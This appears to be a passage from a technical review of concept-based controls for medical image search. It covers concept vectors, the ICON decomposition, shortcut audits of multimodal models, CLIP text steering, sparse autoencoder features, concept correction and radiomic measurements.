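Hospitals differ in their scanners, stains, patients and labelling habits, and a concept vector can reflect any of these differences. Maksudov and colleagues compared vectors for atelectasis from two large collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. They built each vector from 500 images, half of them with atelectasis.

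| Vectors compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two single vectors, both from NIH | 0.27 |
| Single vectors, one from each collection | 0.10 |
| Two averaged vectors, both from NIH | 0.97 |
| Averaged vectors, one from each collection | 0.41 |
| A single NIH vector and a random vector | 0.00 |

The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.41 across collections, which is an angle of 66 degrees. This is far above chance, and they see it as evidence that the vectors generalise. But averaging had already removed nearly all the random variation within each collection, so the remaining gap reflects a real difference between the collections.

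The easiest remedy is for each hospital to compute vectors from its own images. A developer who wants one vector for several hospitals can balance the probe set, with the same share of positive and negative images from each. No published study has tested either remedy in image search. Atelectasis was also one of the findings the vectors captured poorly, so a more visible concept might transfer better.

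### A concept can be readable without being used

A linear classifier may detect gland fusion in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use fusion to make a diagnosis. This is a problem for explaining the network's diagnoses but hardly affects a search slider, which only needs the concept to be detectable in the embedding.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that TCAV and similar methods go wrong because they examine one concept at a time. If a network relies on a patient's sex, then income may look important too, simply because the two are correlated. Their method, ICON, considers all the labelled concepts together with the diagnosis:

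1. It finds a weighted mix of the concepts and a weighted mix of the layer's activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It then removes that pair and looks for the next.
2. Within each pair, it goes through the concepts in order of weight, and credits each one only with variation that the earlier ones haven't explained.
3. It adds up the credit for each concept and reports how much of the layer's variation remains unexplained.

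Suppose an activation depends only on sex, and the correlation between sex and income is 0.6. Income alone explains $0.6^2=36\%$ of the activation's variation. Once sex is accounted for, income explains no additional variation, so its share is zero.

The same rule can divide credit unfairly when both concepts matter. For example, suppose two concepts each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. If the activation equals the first concept plus 0.9 times the second, their real effects are nearly equal, but the first gets 82% of the credit and the second 18%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that shared variation can't be uniquely assigned to either concept, and chose the rule because it reduces false alarms.

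To test ICON on skin images, researchers added a picture of a microscope lens to some melanoma images. In a network trained without the lens, ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, even when the lens and melanoma were strongly correlated in the test images. An ordinary linear classifier gave it up to 12%. In networks trained on images with the lens, ICON's figure at the output rose to 43% as the shortcut became more common. In a similar test, pattern vectors gave about 9% to a timestamp that was absent from the network's training images, so a better-aligned vector can still make an unused concept look important.

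Two studies of brain scans show what ICON can add when the true answer is unknown. In the first, a network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. In the second, a network estimated people's age. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in its output to age and less than 1% to the other concepts with a measurable share, leaving 22% unexplained. The linear classifiers also ranked employment status and sex highly, but two follow-up tests found no evidence that the network depended on either.

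ICON still assumes that concepts have linear effects, and it can't detect a shortcut missing from its list. Including the diagnosis also makes clinical features harder to assess. If a network recognises grade 4 cancer by its fused glands, ICON might attribute most of the effect to "grade 4" and little to "fusion". ICON is therefore better suited to screening for shortcuts than to checking whether a network uses the right medical evidence.

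### Auditing for shortcuts that nobody listed

Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) instead test thousands of concepts at once in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They study models that accept images and text and answer in words. Experts couldn't label images for so many concepts, so a second model, trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well each word fits each image. The word list includes the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms.

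A regression then turns each word's scores into a concept vector in the activations of the model under study. A word's importance is the average change in the log-probability of an answer, such as "malignant", when the activations move a small step along that word's vector. With so many words, some will look important by chance, so the researchers repeat the analysis on resampled images and divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts.

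The first tests of the method used synthetic pictures. For six of eight pairs of features, such as squares and circles, the importance scores correlated well with the effect of changing the feature. The method failed for the other two pairs, which concerned position in the image. In a harder test, a feature went with one answer in the training images and the opposite answer in the audit images. The method identified the direction of the feature's effect on the model 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between images and answers.

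On photographs of skin lesions, the concept vectors for "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) raised the probability of "malignant". The images that best matched these vectors showed blue and purple ink, not tattoos or bleeding. Dermatologists often use this ink to mark a lesion for biopsy, so the model was using a sign of a doctor's suspicion as evidence of cancer.

Ink-related concepts were important for darker skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but for lighter skin only when it had none. Janizek and colleagues tested this by adding purple dots to artificial pictures of healthy skin, and the model's answers changed as predicted. In another model, words such as "neck" and "collar" lowered the predicted probability of malignancy, and lesions shown on a face or neck did receive lower probabilities than lesions on plain skin. On chest X-rays, one of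 the top concepts was "wiring", which referred to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

These tests are stronger evidence than a TCAV score alone, because the researchers changed the suspected feature and observed the result. They tested small open models from the OpenFlamingo family, first released in 2023, so the shortcuts may not occur in newer systems. The method also needs access to a model's gradients, which companies don't provide for most commercial models.

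Labelling images by caption matching could make new search sliders almost effortless to build, but the names can be wrong. A slider called "purpura" built this way might return pictures of ink. Looking at the images that score highest on the vector, as Janizek and colleagues did, would reveal the mistake before a clinician used the slider.

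## Retrieval experiments with other kinds of concept control

Caption matching is one alternative to learning a concept vector from labelled probe images. Researchers have also steered image comparison or search with features that a sparse autoencoder learns without labels, with concepts that a network predicts and the user corrects, and with measurements computed from the image. A typed phrase, a sparse feature and a corrected concept can all act as a vector added to the query's embedding, so the slider's algebra still applies to them. These vectors differ in where they come from and in the resources needed to obtain them.

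### Steering with words

An image–text model has one encoder for pictures and another for text. Training on captioned pictures places each picture close to its own caption in a shared embedding space. CLIP is the best-known model of this kind. Because a phrase has an embedding too, a user can add one phrase to a query and subtract another:

$$q'=q+a\,t_{\text{wanted}}-b\,t_{\text{unwanted}}.$$

In cosine search, this ranks each gallery image $g$ by

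$$g\cdot q+a\,g\cdot t_{\text{wanted}}-b\,g\cdot t_{\text{unwanted}}.$$

The last two products measure how well each phrase fits the image, which the model learned to score. If $a=b$, whatever the two phrases share cancels, so "fused glands" minus "separate glands" works much like a relative vector.

An online demo, *CLIP Progressive Steering Pipeline*, offers this control for everyday photographs. If someone searches for "a cozy living room", a language model might suggest "warm lighting" as a wanted attribute and "cluttered" as an unwanted one. The user can edit both lists and adjust $a$ and $b$, which start at 0.4. The demo includes a user study with 22 searches but doesn't report the study's results.

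In pathology, a phrase can match the wrong tissue. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) used CONCH, an image–text model for tissue, to score patches for named concepts. Patches of fat cells scored high for "fibrous tissue", so a slider built from that phrase could retrieve images of fat.

Sun and colleagues checked the concepts in their slide classifier by retrieving five high-scoring patches for each one and asking a pathologist whether the concept was present. The same check would work for a search engine, and it takes much less effort than labelling 100 images. Five patches can show that a concept is misnamed, but probably not that it has a subtler fault, such as scoring darkly stained patches higher.

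#### Asking for one finding without another

A user who types "no pneumonia" may get worse results than one who leaves pneumonia out. In *CXR-Retrieve*, Erez, Kimhi and colleagues (2026) tested 145 short text queries on 5,159 chest X-rays. They took CXR-CLIP, a model trained to match X-rays with full radiology reports, and fine-tuned it on short queries. The table shows how many of the top five results satisfied the whole query.

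| Type of query | Example | CXR-CLIP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finding | "Edema" | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Two findings | "Edema and consolidation" | 11.1% | 19.6% |
| One finding without another | "Edema and no consolidation" | 20.0% | 42.0% |

The low scores for two findings are partly due to rarity, since half of those queries had fewer than 50 correct images in the gallery. The scores for "no" need another explanation. Only 2.7% of CXR-CLIP's results for these queries showed both findings, and another 20.0% were correct. About 23% therefore showed the wanted finding at all, compared with 50% when the query named that finding alone. Adding "and no consolidation" to a query for oedema mostly made the search worse at finding oedema. The word "consolidation" may have led the search to return images that showed only consolidation, but the published figures don't include a count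 of these.

After fine-tuning with the new training objective, about 44% of the results showed the wanted finding. This objective pulls an image towards queries that agree with its findings and pushes it away from queries that contradict them. Fine-tuning with CLIP's ordinary objective reached 35.5%, so most of the gain seems to come from training on short queries that include "no".

The true performance is also uncertain because software extracted the labels from radiology reports. It left 81% of the label slots blank, and the main test counts a blank as "absent".

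Subtracting a consolidation vector would avoid the word "no", but Erez and colleagues did not include this in their comparison. Subtraction would still mean "less consolidation than the query", and "less" is as ambiguous here as it is for a slider.

#### Searching with an image and a named finding

Users can also specify in text which part of an image the engine should compare. In *RadIR* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a chest X-ray or CT scan and names an anatomical structure, and the engine looks for images that are similar in that structure. The training data came from radiology reports, so nobody had to label images by hand.

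The same group's newer system, MedReCo, also accepts findings and diseases (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *A Vision–language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology*). The group used software to split reports into descriptions of 42 structures, 69 findings and 28 diseases. They then trained the network on triplets of images, much as Google trained SMILY, but the ranking of each triplet depends on which structure, finding or disease is named. Two CT scans can therefore be close together for "aorta" and far apart for "lymph nodes". The pathologists who used SMILY had asked for this kind of choice.

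MedReCo's first result was relevant more often than that of the strongest earlier model in every retrieval setting:

- When the queries and the gallery came from different hospitals, the gain was 11.4 percentage points for chest X-rays and 7.8 for CT.
- On six groups of findings that are easily confused, the average gain was 8.6 points. It was largest (17.2 points) for telling a kidney swollen with urine from cysts near its centre, and smallest (1.7 points) in another group.

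These gains don't show how much naming a finding helped, because MedReCo also differed from the earlier models in training data and design. The earlier models couldn't accept a named finding, so they ranked images by overall similarity. Running MedReCo with the wrong finding, or with none, would separate the effect of naming the finding from the effects of data and design.

In composed retrieval, the user supplies an image and a phrase describing how the target should differ from it. This is closer to the slider than naming a finding, which doesn't let the user ask for *more* of that finding. *Histopathology Multi-modal Embedding for Pathology Composed Retrieval* (2025) includes a test of composed retrieval for tissue images. GPT-5, a language model, wrote the test phrases using captions that each describe several images. It picked a source image and a target image, then described how the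 target differs from the source. These phrases reflect comparisons in published captions, which may differ from what a pathologist would ask for during a difficult case.

Pathology search engines can already accept text alone as a query. When Wang and colleagues searched with a written description of one type of lung cancer, four of the top five slides showed that type and the fifth showed a related one. This is a single example, and it tests searching by diagnosis rather than by a feature such as gland fusion.

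### Features that nobody labelled

A sparse autoencoder, which finds its features without labels, converts an embedding or inner activation $v$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild $v$:

$$z=\sigma\big(E(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=Dz+b .$$

Here $E$ and $D$ are matrices, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that helps keep the list sparse. In the standard version, training minimises

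$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where the second term penalises a list with many large entries. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Its column in $D$, written $d_j$, is a direction in the network's activation space, so it can serve as a concept vector. Changing a feature from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ shifts the rebuilt activations by

$$(z_j'-z_j)\,d_j .$$

If $v$ is the embedding used for search, this is the same operation as moving a slider. If $v$ comes from an inner layer, later layers change the effect.

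The features still need names. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) assigned them automatically in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They recorded how strongly each feature responds to a set of images, and used CLIP to score how well each word on a list fits the same images. Each feature gets the word whose scores across the images best match its responses. If the scoring model confused fat with fibrous tissue, the names would contain the same mistake.

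There are also different ways to turn a feature up. Kulkarni and colleagues overwrite its value with a fixed number. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, multiply it instead:

$$z_j'=z_j(1+m),\qquad -1\le m\le 1 .$$

Setting $m=-1$ reduces the feature to zero, and $m=1$ doubles it. But a feature that starts at zero stays at zero, so a pathologist could not use this rule to ask for fused glands if that feature was inactive in the query. Overwriting the value instead of scaling it avoids this problem.

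#### Do only 10 to 15% of features work?

Labarta and colleagues say that about 10–15% of CLIP's features can be steered meaningfully. The figure comes from *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). It is accurate for what that paper measured, but the paper did not measure search.

Joseph and colleagues raised one feature at a time and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of thousands of words. A feature scores 1 if it moves all the probability onto one word and 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten. Of the 12,000 features they examined in one late layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable at a threshold of 0.1, and about 100 of those were "perfectly" steerable.

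A feature scores well on this measure if its effect is narrow, whether or not the effect is the expected one, so a feature that raised "carrot" and "organization" equally would score well. A similar share of CLIP's own neurons passed the test, so the low share isn't specific to sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder's advantage was having many more features than CLIP had neurons. In a sample of a quarter of each, the features covered about 550 words and the neurons about 50.

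Kulkarni and colleagues tested 65,536 features from a larger CLIP model in a different way. They gave a chatbot a blank white image, raised one feature, asked what the image showed, and measured how close the one-word answer was to the feature's name. Their results depend heavily on what counts as success:

| Study | A feature counts as steerable if | Steerable features |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | its steerability score exceeds 0.1 | 11% |
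| Kulkarni and colleagues | the answer fits its name better than for the average feature | 44% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | the answer fits its name better than for the average ordinary neuron | 73% |

In the second study, only 18.84% of features were both interpretable and steerable. A feature counted as interpretable if it matched its name better than average. The threshold for steerability was also an average, so a low overlap is partly built in. A more useful result is that interpretable features were only slightly more likely to be steerable than the rest (49% compared with 41%). When Kulkarni and colleagues used ordinary neurons as the baseline for steering, 29% of features were both interpretable and steerable.

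None of these percentages can be applied to search. Kulkarni and colleagues added 1,329 concepts to the autoencoders by name, then compared how well each concept steered the chatbot and an image generator. The correlation was only 0.06, so a search engine would need its own test. The nearest evidence for search comes from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, in which the "germany" feature brought up a German police vehicle.

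#### Concepts the autoencoder misses

The feature a user wants may also not exist. Kulkarni and colleagues measured what share of the words in several lists were the best name for at least one feature. The share was 96.3% for a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% for two longer lists based on ImageNet, the photograph collection they had used to train the autoencoder.

Coverage fell to 28.0% for the 20,000 most common English words. This figure overstates the problem, because many common words don't describe anything visible, and a word can go unmatched when a near-synonym fits a suitable feature better. The gaps in the ImageNet lists are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that an autoencoder trained on tissue could also miss gland fusion.

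To fill such gaps, Kulkarni and colleagues remove the least useful features and train a small extra network for concepts the user lists by name. CLIP supplies the labels, so adding a concept requires more training but no hand-labelled images. Across their tests, interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average.

#### Tests on medical images

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* tests whether a few features are enough for search, using autoencoders trained on slices of 1,844 CT and MRI scans. Searching with only the five strongest features of each image kept 97.7% of the full embedding's retrieval quality for one network and 92.8% for another.

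These percentages make the method look better than it is. Quality here is the average cosine similarity between the query and its results in the original embedding space. For the first network, it was 0.98 with the full embedding and 0.93 with a single feature. Without the average similarity for randomly chosen images, it's hard to tell how much of the 0.93 is due to the feature.

The study's automatic naming also worked better for some features than for others. A second model picked the right description out of five for 70 of 100 features from one network and 83 of 100 from the other, but the researchers had selected the features that looked most coherent. They then searched by text for "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient". One network returned images of the chest, while the other returned the right part of the body but didn't account for the patient's age.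 The scans covered only normal anatomy, so the test can't show whether the features capture subtle signs of cancer.

Labarta and colleagues give a medical example of steering a classifier. The classifier misdiagnosed a melanoma when the word "regular" was placed over the picture, and suppressing a feature that responds to text restored the right answer. In a separate study of their tool, all eight machine-learning practitioners managed to correct errors in CLIP's labels for everyday images, and seven relied mainly on turning features down. Participants also worried about side effects and that a fix for one image might not work on others. None of the tasks involved search, and the participants were not clinicians.

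#### Ignoring a feature in both images

Sparse features can do something a slider can't, which is to leave a concept out of the comparison. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues, in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, give each feature a weight chosen by the user. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the feature lists of two images and $w$ is the list of weights, their similarity is

$$\cos(w\odot u_1,\;w\odot u_2),$$

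where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. A weight of zero removes a feature from both images.

Experiments on pictures of clothes tested the effect of ignoring certain features or counting only certain features. Ignoring the pattern features raised the average similarity between striped and plain garments from 0.53 to 0.72. Counting only sleeve features lowered the similarity between long-sleeved and short-sleeved garments from 0.49 to 0.09. But ignoring the neckline barely changed the similarity between V-necks and crew necks (0.63 to 0.64), probably because other differences between the garments mattered more.

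A pathologist could use such weights to ignore inflammation, if a few features captured it and nothing else. The clothing test shows that the weights change similarity scores as intended, but not whether users would prefer the resulting search results.

### Correcting the concepts in an embedding

When a user corrects the concepts in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, this changes only the predicted class, not the embedding used for search. One way to make the corrections affect search is to add another layer after the concepts and search with that layer's output. *Are They the Same Picture?* (Balloli, Beery and Bondi-Kelly, 2024) found that this retrieved images poorly.

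Their own system, CHAIR, keeps the original embedding and adds the concepts to it. The network computes an embedding $z$, predicts a list of concepts $c$ from it, and searches with

$$z'=z+\omega(c),$$

where $\omega$ is a linear layer that converts the concepts into a vector of the same length as $z$. If the user changes the list from $c$ to $\hat c$, the search embedding moves by

$$\omega(\hat c)-\omega(c)=\sum_j(\hat c_j-c_j)\,w_j ,$$

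where $w_j$ is the part of $\omega$ that belongs to concept $j$. Each $w_j$ is therefore a concept vector, and a correction is a step along it. The worse the network's prediction was, the longer the step.

In CHAIR, the user can mark a concept as present or absent but cannot request a small change, such as "slightly more fused". Marking a concept present sets its value near the top of the range of predictions seen in training, and marking it absent sets the value near the bottom.

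Training has two stages. In the first, the system learns to recognise concepts and classes, and to add the concepts to the embedding. In the second, it trains with random subsets of the concepts corrected, because a real user will rarely correct them all. To test this, a program simulated users' corrections by copying the right answers from the dataset's labels. When it corrected up to 80% of the concepts, the second stage improved recall by 5–25%.

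Balloli and colleagues tested CHAIR on 11,788 pictures of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour. They trained it on half the species and searched among the other half. A search succeeded if at least one of the first $k$ results showed the right species. Without any corrections, CHAIR's success rate was 15–20% higher than that of either an ordinary network or a standard bottleneck model for $k=1$, 5 and 10. With all 112 concepts corrected, its success rate was nearly perfect at $k=10$.

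The near-perfect score is weak evidence of what a person could achieve. If birds of the same species have nearly the same concepts, 112 correct answers about the query and every gallery image almost identify the species. Correcting the query alone also helped, and this is more realistic because a pathologist could correct a few concepts for the case at hand, while a hospital can't ask experts to correct its whole archive.

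Corrections from real users will also be less accurate than labels. When clinicians corrected a bottleneck model for skin lesions, their changes generally improved the list of features but not the diagnosis. Balloli and colleagues leave studies with people to future work.

CHAIR's corrections also describe what is actually in the query, so the bird test doesn't cover requests for more of a concept than the query has. CHAIR might handle such requests too, because they would move the embedding along the same vector, but it was trained only with true labels, so its response to a deliberately false one is unknown.

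CHAIR's main drawback is that every training image must be labelled for every concept, so adding a concept means more labelling and more training. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids hand labelling by having a language model propose concepts and an object detector look for them in each picture. The system converts both pictures and text queries into lists of concepts and compares the lists, so a user can see which concepts produced a match. Image retrieval was on average 2.48% worse than with CLIP, a small loss for that transparency.

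This seems unlikely to work for tissue, because an object detector can find a wheel or a beak, but "silky" tissue isn't an object. Shi and colleagues also warn that earlier bottleneck models with enough concepts can classify accurately even when the concept layer is random. Good results therefore don't prove that the concepts match their names.

### Searching by measurement

Software can measure some clinical features, so they need no learned vector. *RadiomicsRetrieval* (Na, Rue and colleagues, 2025) is a search engine for tumours on brain MRI and lung CT that uses 72 measurements per tumour: 14 of shape, 18 of brightness distribution, and 40 of texture.

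The user can search with an image, by clicking on a tumour in a scan, or with any subset of the measurements, such as volume alone. For measurement queries, a second encoder converts each measurement's name and value into a single combined embedding. Training places this embedding close to the image embedding of the same tumour, and uses random subsets of the measurements so that the encoder learns to handle incomplete queries.

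The table shows how well the measurements of the top five results correlated with those of the query tumour.

| Type of search | Brain tumours | Lung tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Random tumours | 0.775 | 0.682 |
| Image query, trained on images only | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| Image query, trained with measurements | 0.920 | 0.886 |
| Measurements as the query | 0.966 | 0.945 |
| Direct comparison of measurements | 0.979 | 0.971 |

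Even randomly selected tumours score high, so the gap between random selection and the best possible score is small. Searching with measurements closes more than 90% of that gap. Searching with an image closes about 70% if training included measurements, and 40–50% if it didn't.

Comparing the tumour measurements directly, without a neural network, gives the best possible score, so it is the better method if an archive has already measured every tumour. But the measurements require someone to outline each tumour in three dimensions, which is slow. The method from Na and colleagues needs outlines only for training. After that, a click is enough to add a tumour to the gallery.

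Training a model to match one kind of similarity can make it worse at matching another. Training with measurements reduced the share of top-five results from the same brain region as the query from 84% to 65%, because the measurements don't include location. Adding a code for anatomical position raised the share to 91%, but the measurements then matched slightly less well (0.896 for an image query).

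Searching by a single measurement is the use of the system most like a slider, and it has the least evidence. Na and colleagues show an example in which a search by volume alone returns tumours of similar size in different places, but they don't report how well each measurement works by itself. One reviewer of the paper asked for a comparison of feature types and another asked for an evaluation with users, but Na and colleagues left both to future work.

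A measurement has a fixed definition, so two radiologists who ask for a volume of 10 cubic centimetres are asking for the same thing. But only mathematically defined features have this precision.

### How the controls compare

The table compares the four alternatives with SMILY's slider. The last column includes only evidence about steering a search or checking the concepts behind it.

| Control | Labels needed | Can the user add a concept? | Must the search model be retrained? | Evidence with clinicians |
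|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept slider | Tens of labelled images per concept | Yes, by labelling images | No | Blinded ratings, and a study with 12 pathologists |
| Words | None per concept, but many captioned images to train the model | Yes, by typing a phrase | No, if it is already an image–text model | A pathologist checked concept names for a classifier |
| Sparse features | None to find features | Only with extra training, if the feature is missing | No, but a second network is needed | Two pathologists named the features in PICASSO |
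| Corrected concepts (CHAIR) | Every concept on every training image | No | Yes | None |
| Measurements (RadiomicsRetrieval) | Outlines of the training tumours | No, but any subset of the 72 measurements works | Yes | None |

No published experiment appears to have compared a slider with any of these alternatives on the same gallery. Words and labelled images would be the easiest to compare, because one pathology image–text model could produce a vector for "fused glands" from each. Blinded pathologists could then rate both sets of results for the same queries.

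The two methods could also be combined. A pathologist could type a phrase, mark whether each retrieved patch shows the concept, and use the marked patches as the probe set for a new slider. This should take less labelling than starting from a random sample, because the search has found likely examples and look-alikes. The patches marked wrong, such as fat returned for "fibrous tissue", could serve as the look-alike negatives that Cai and colleagues suggest.
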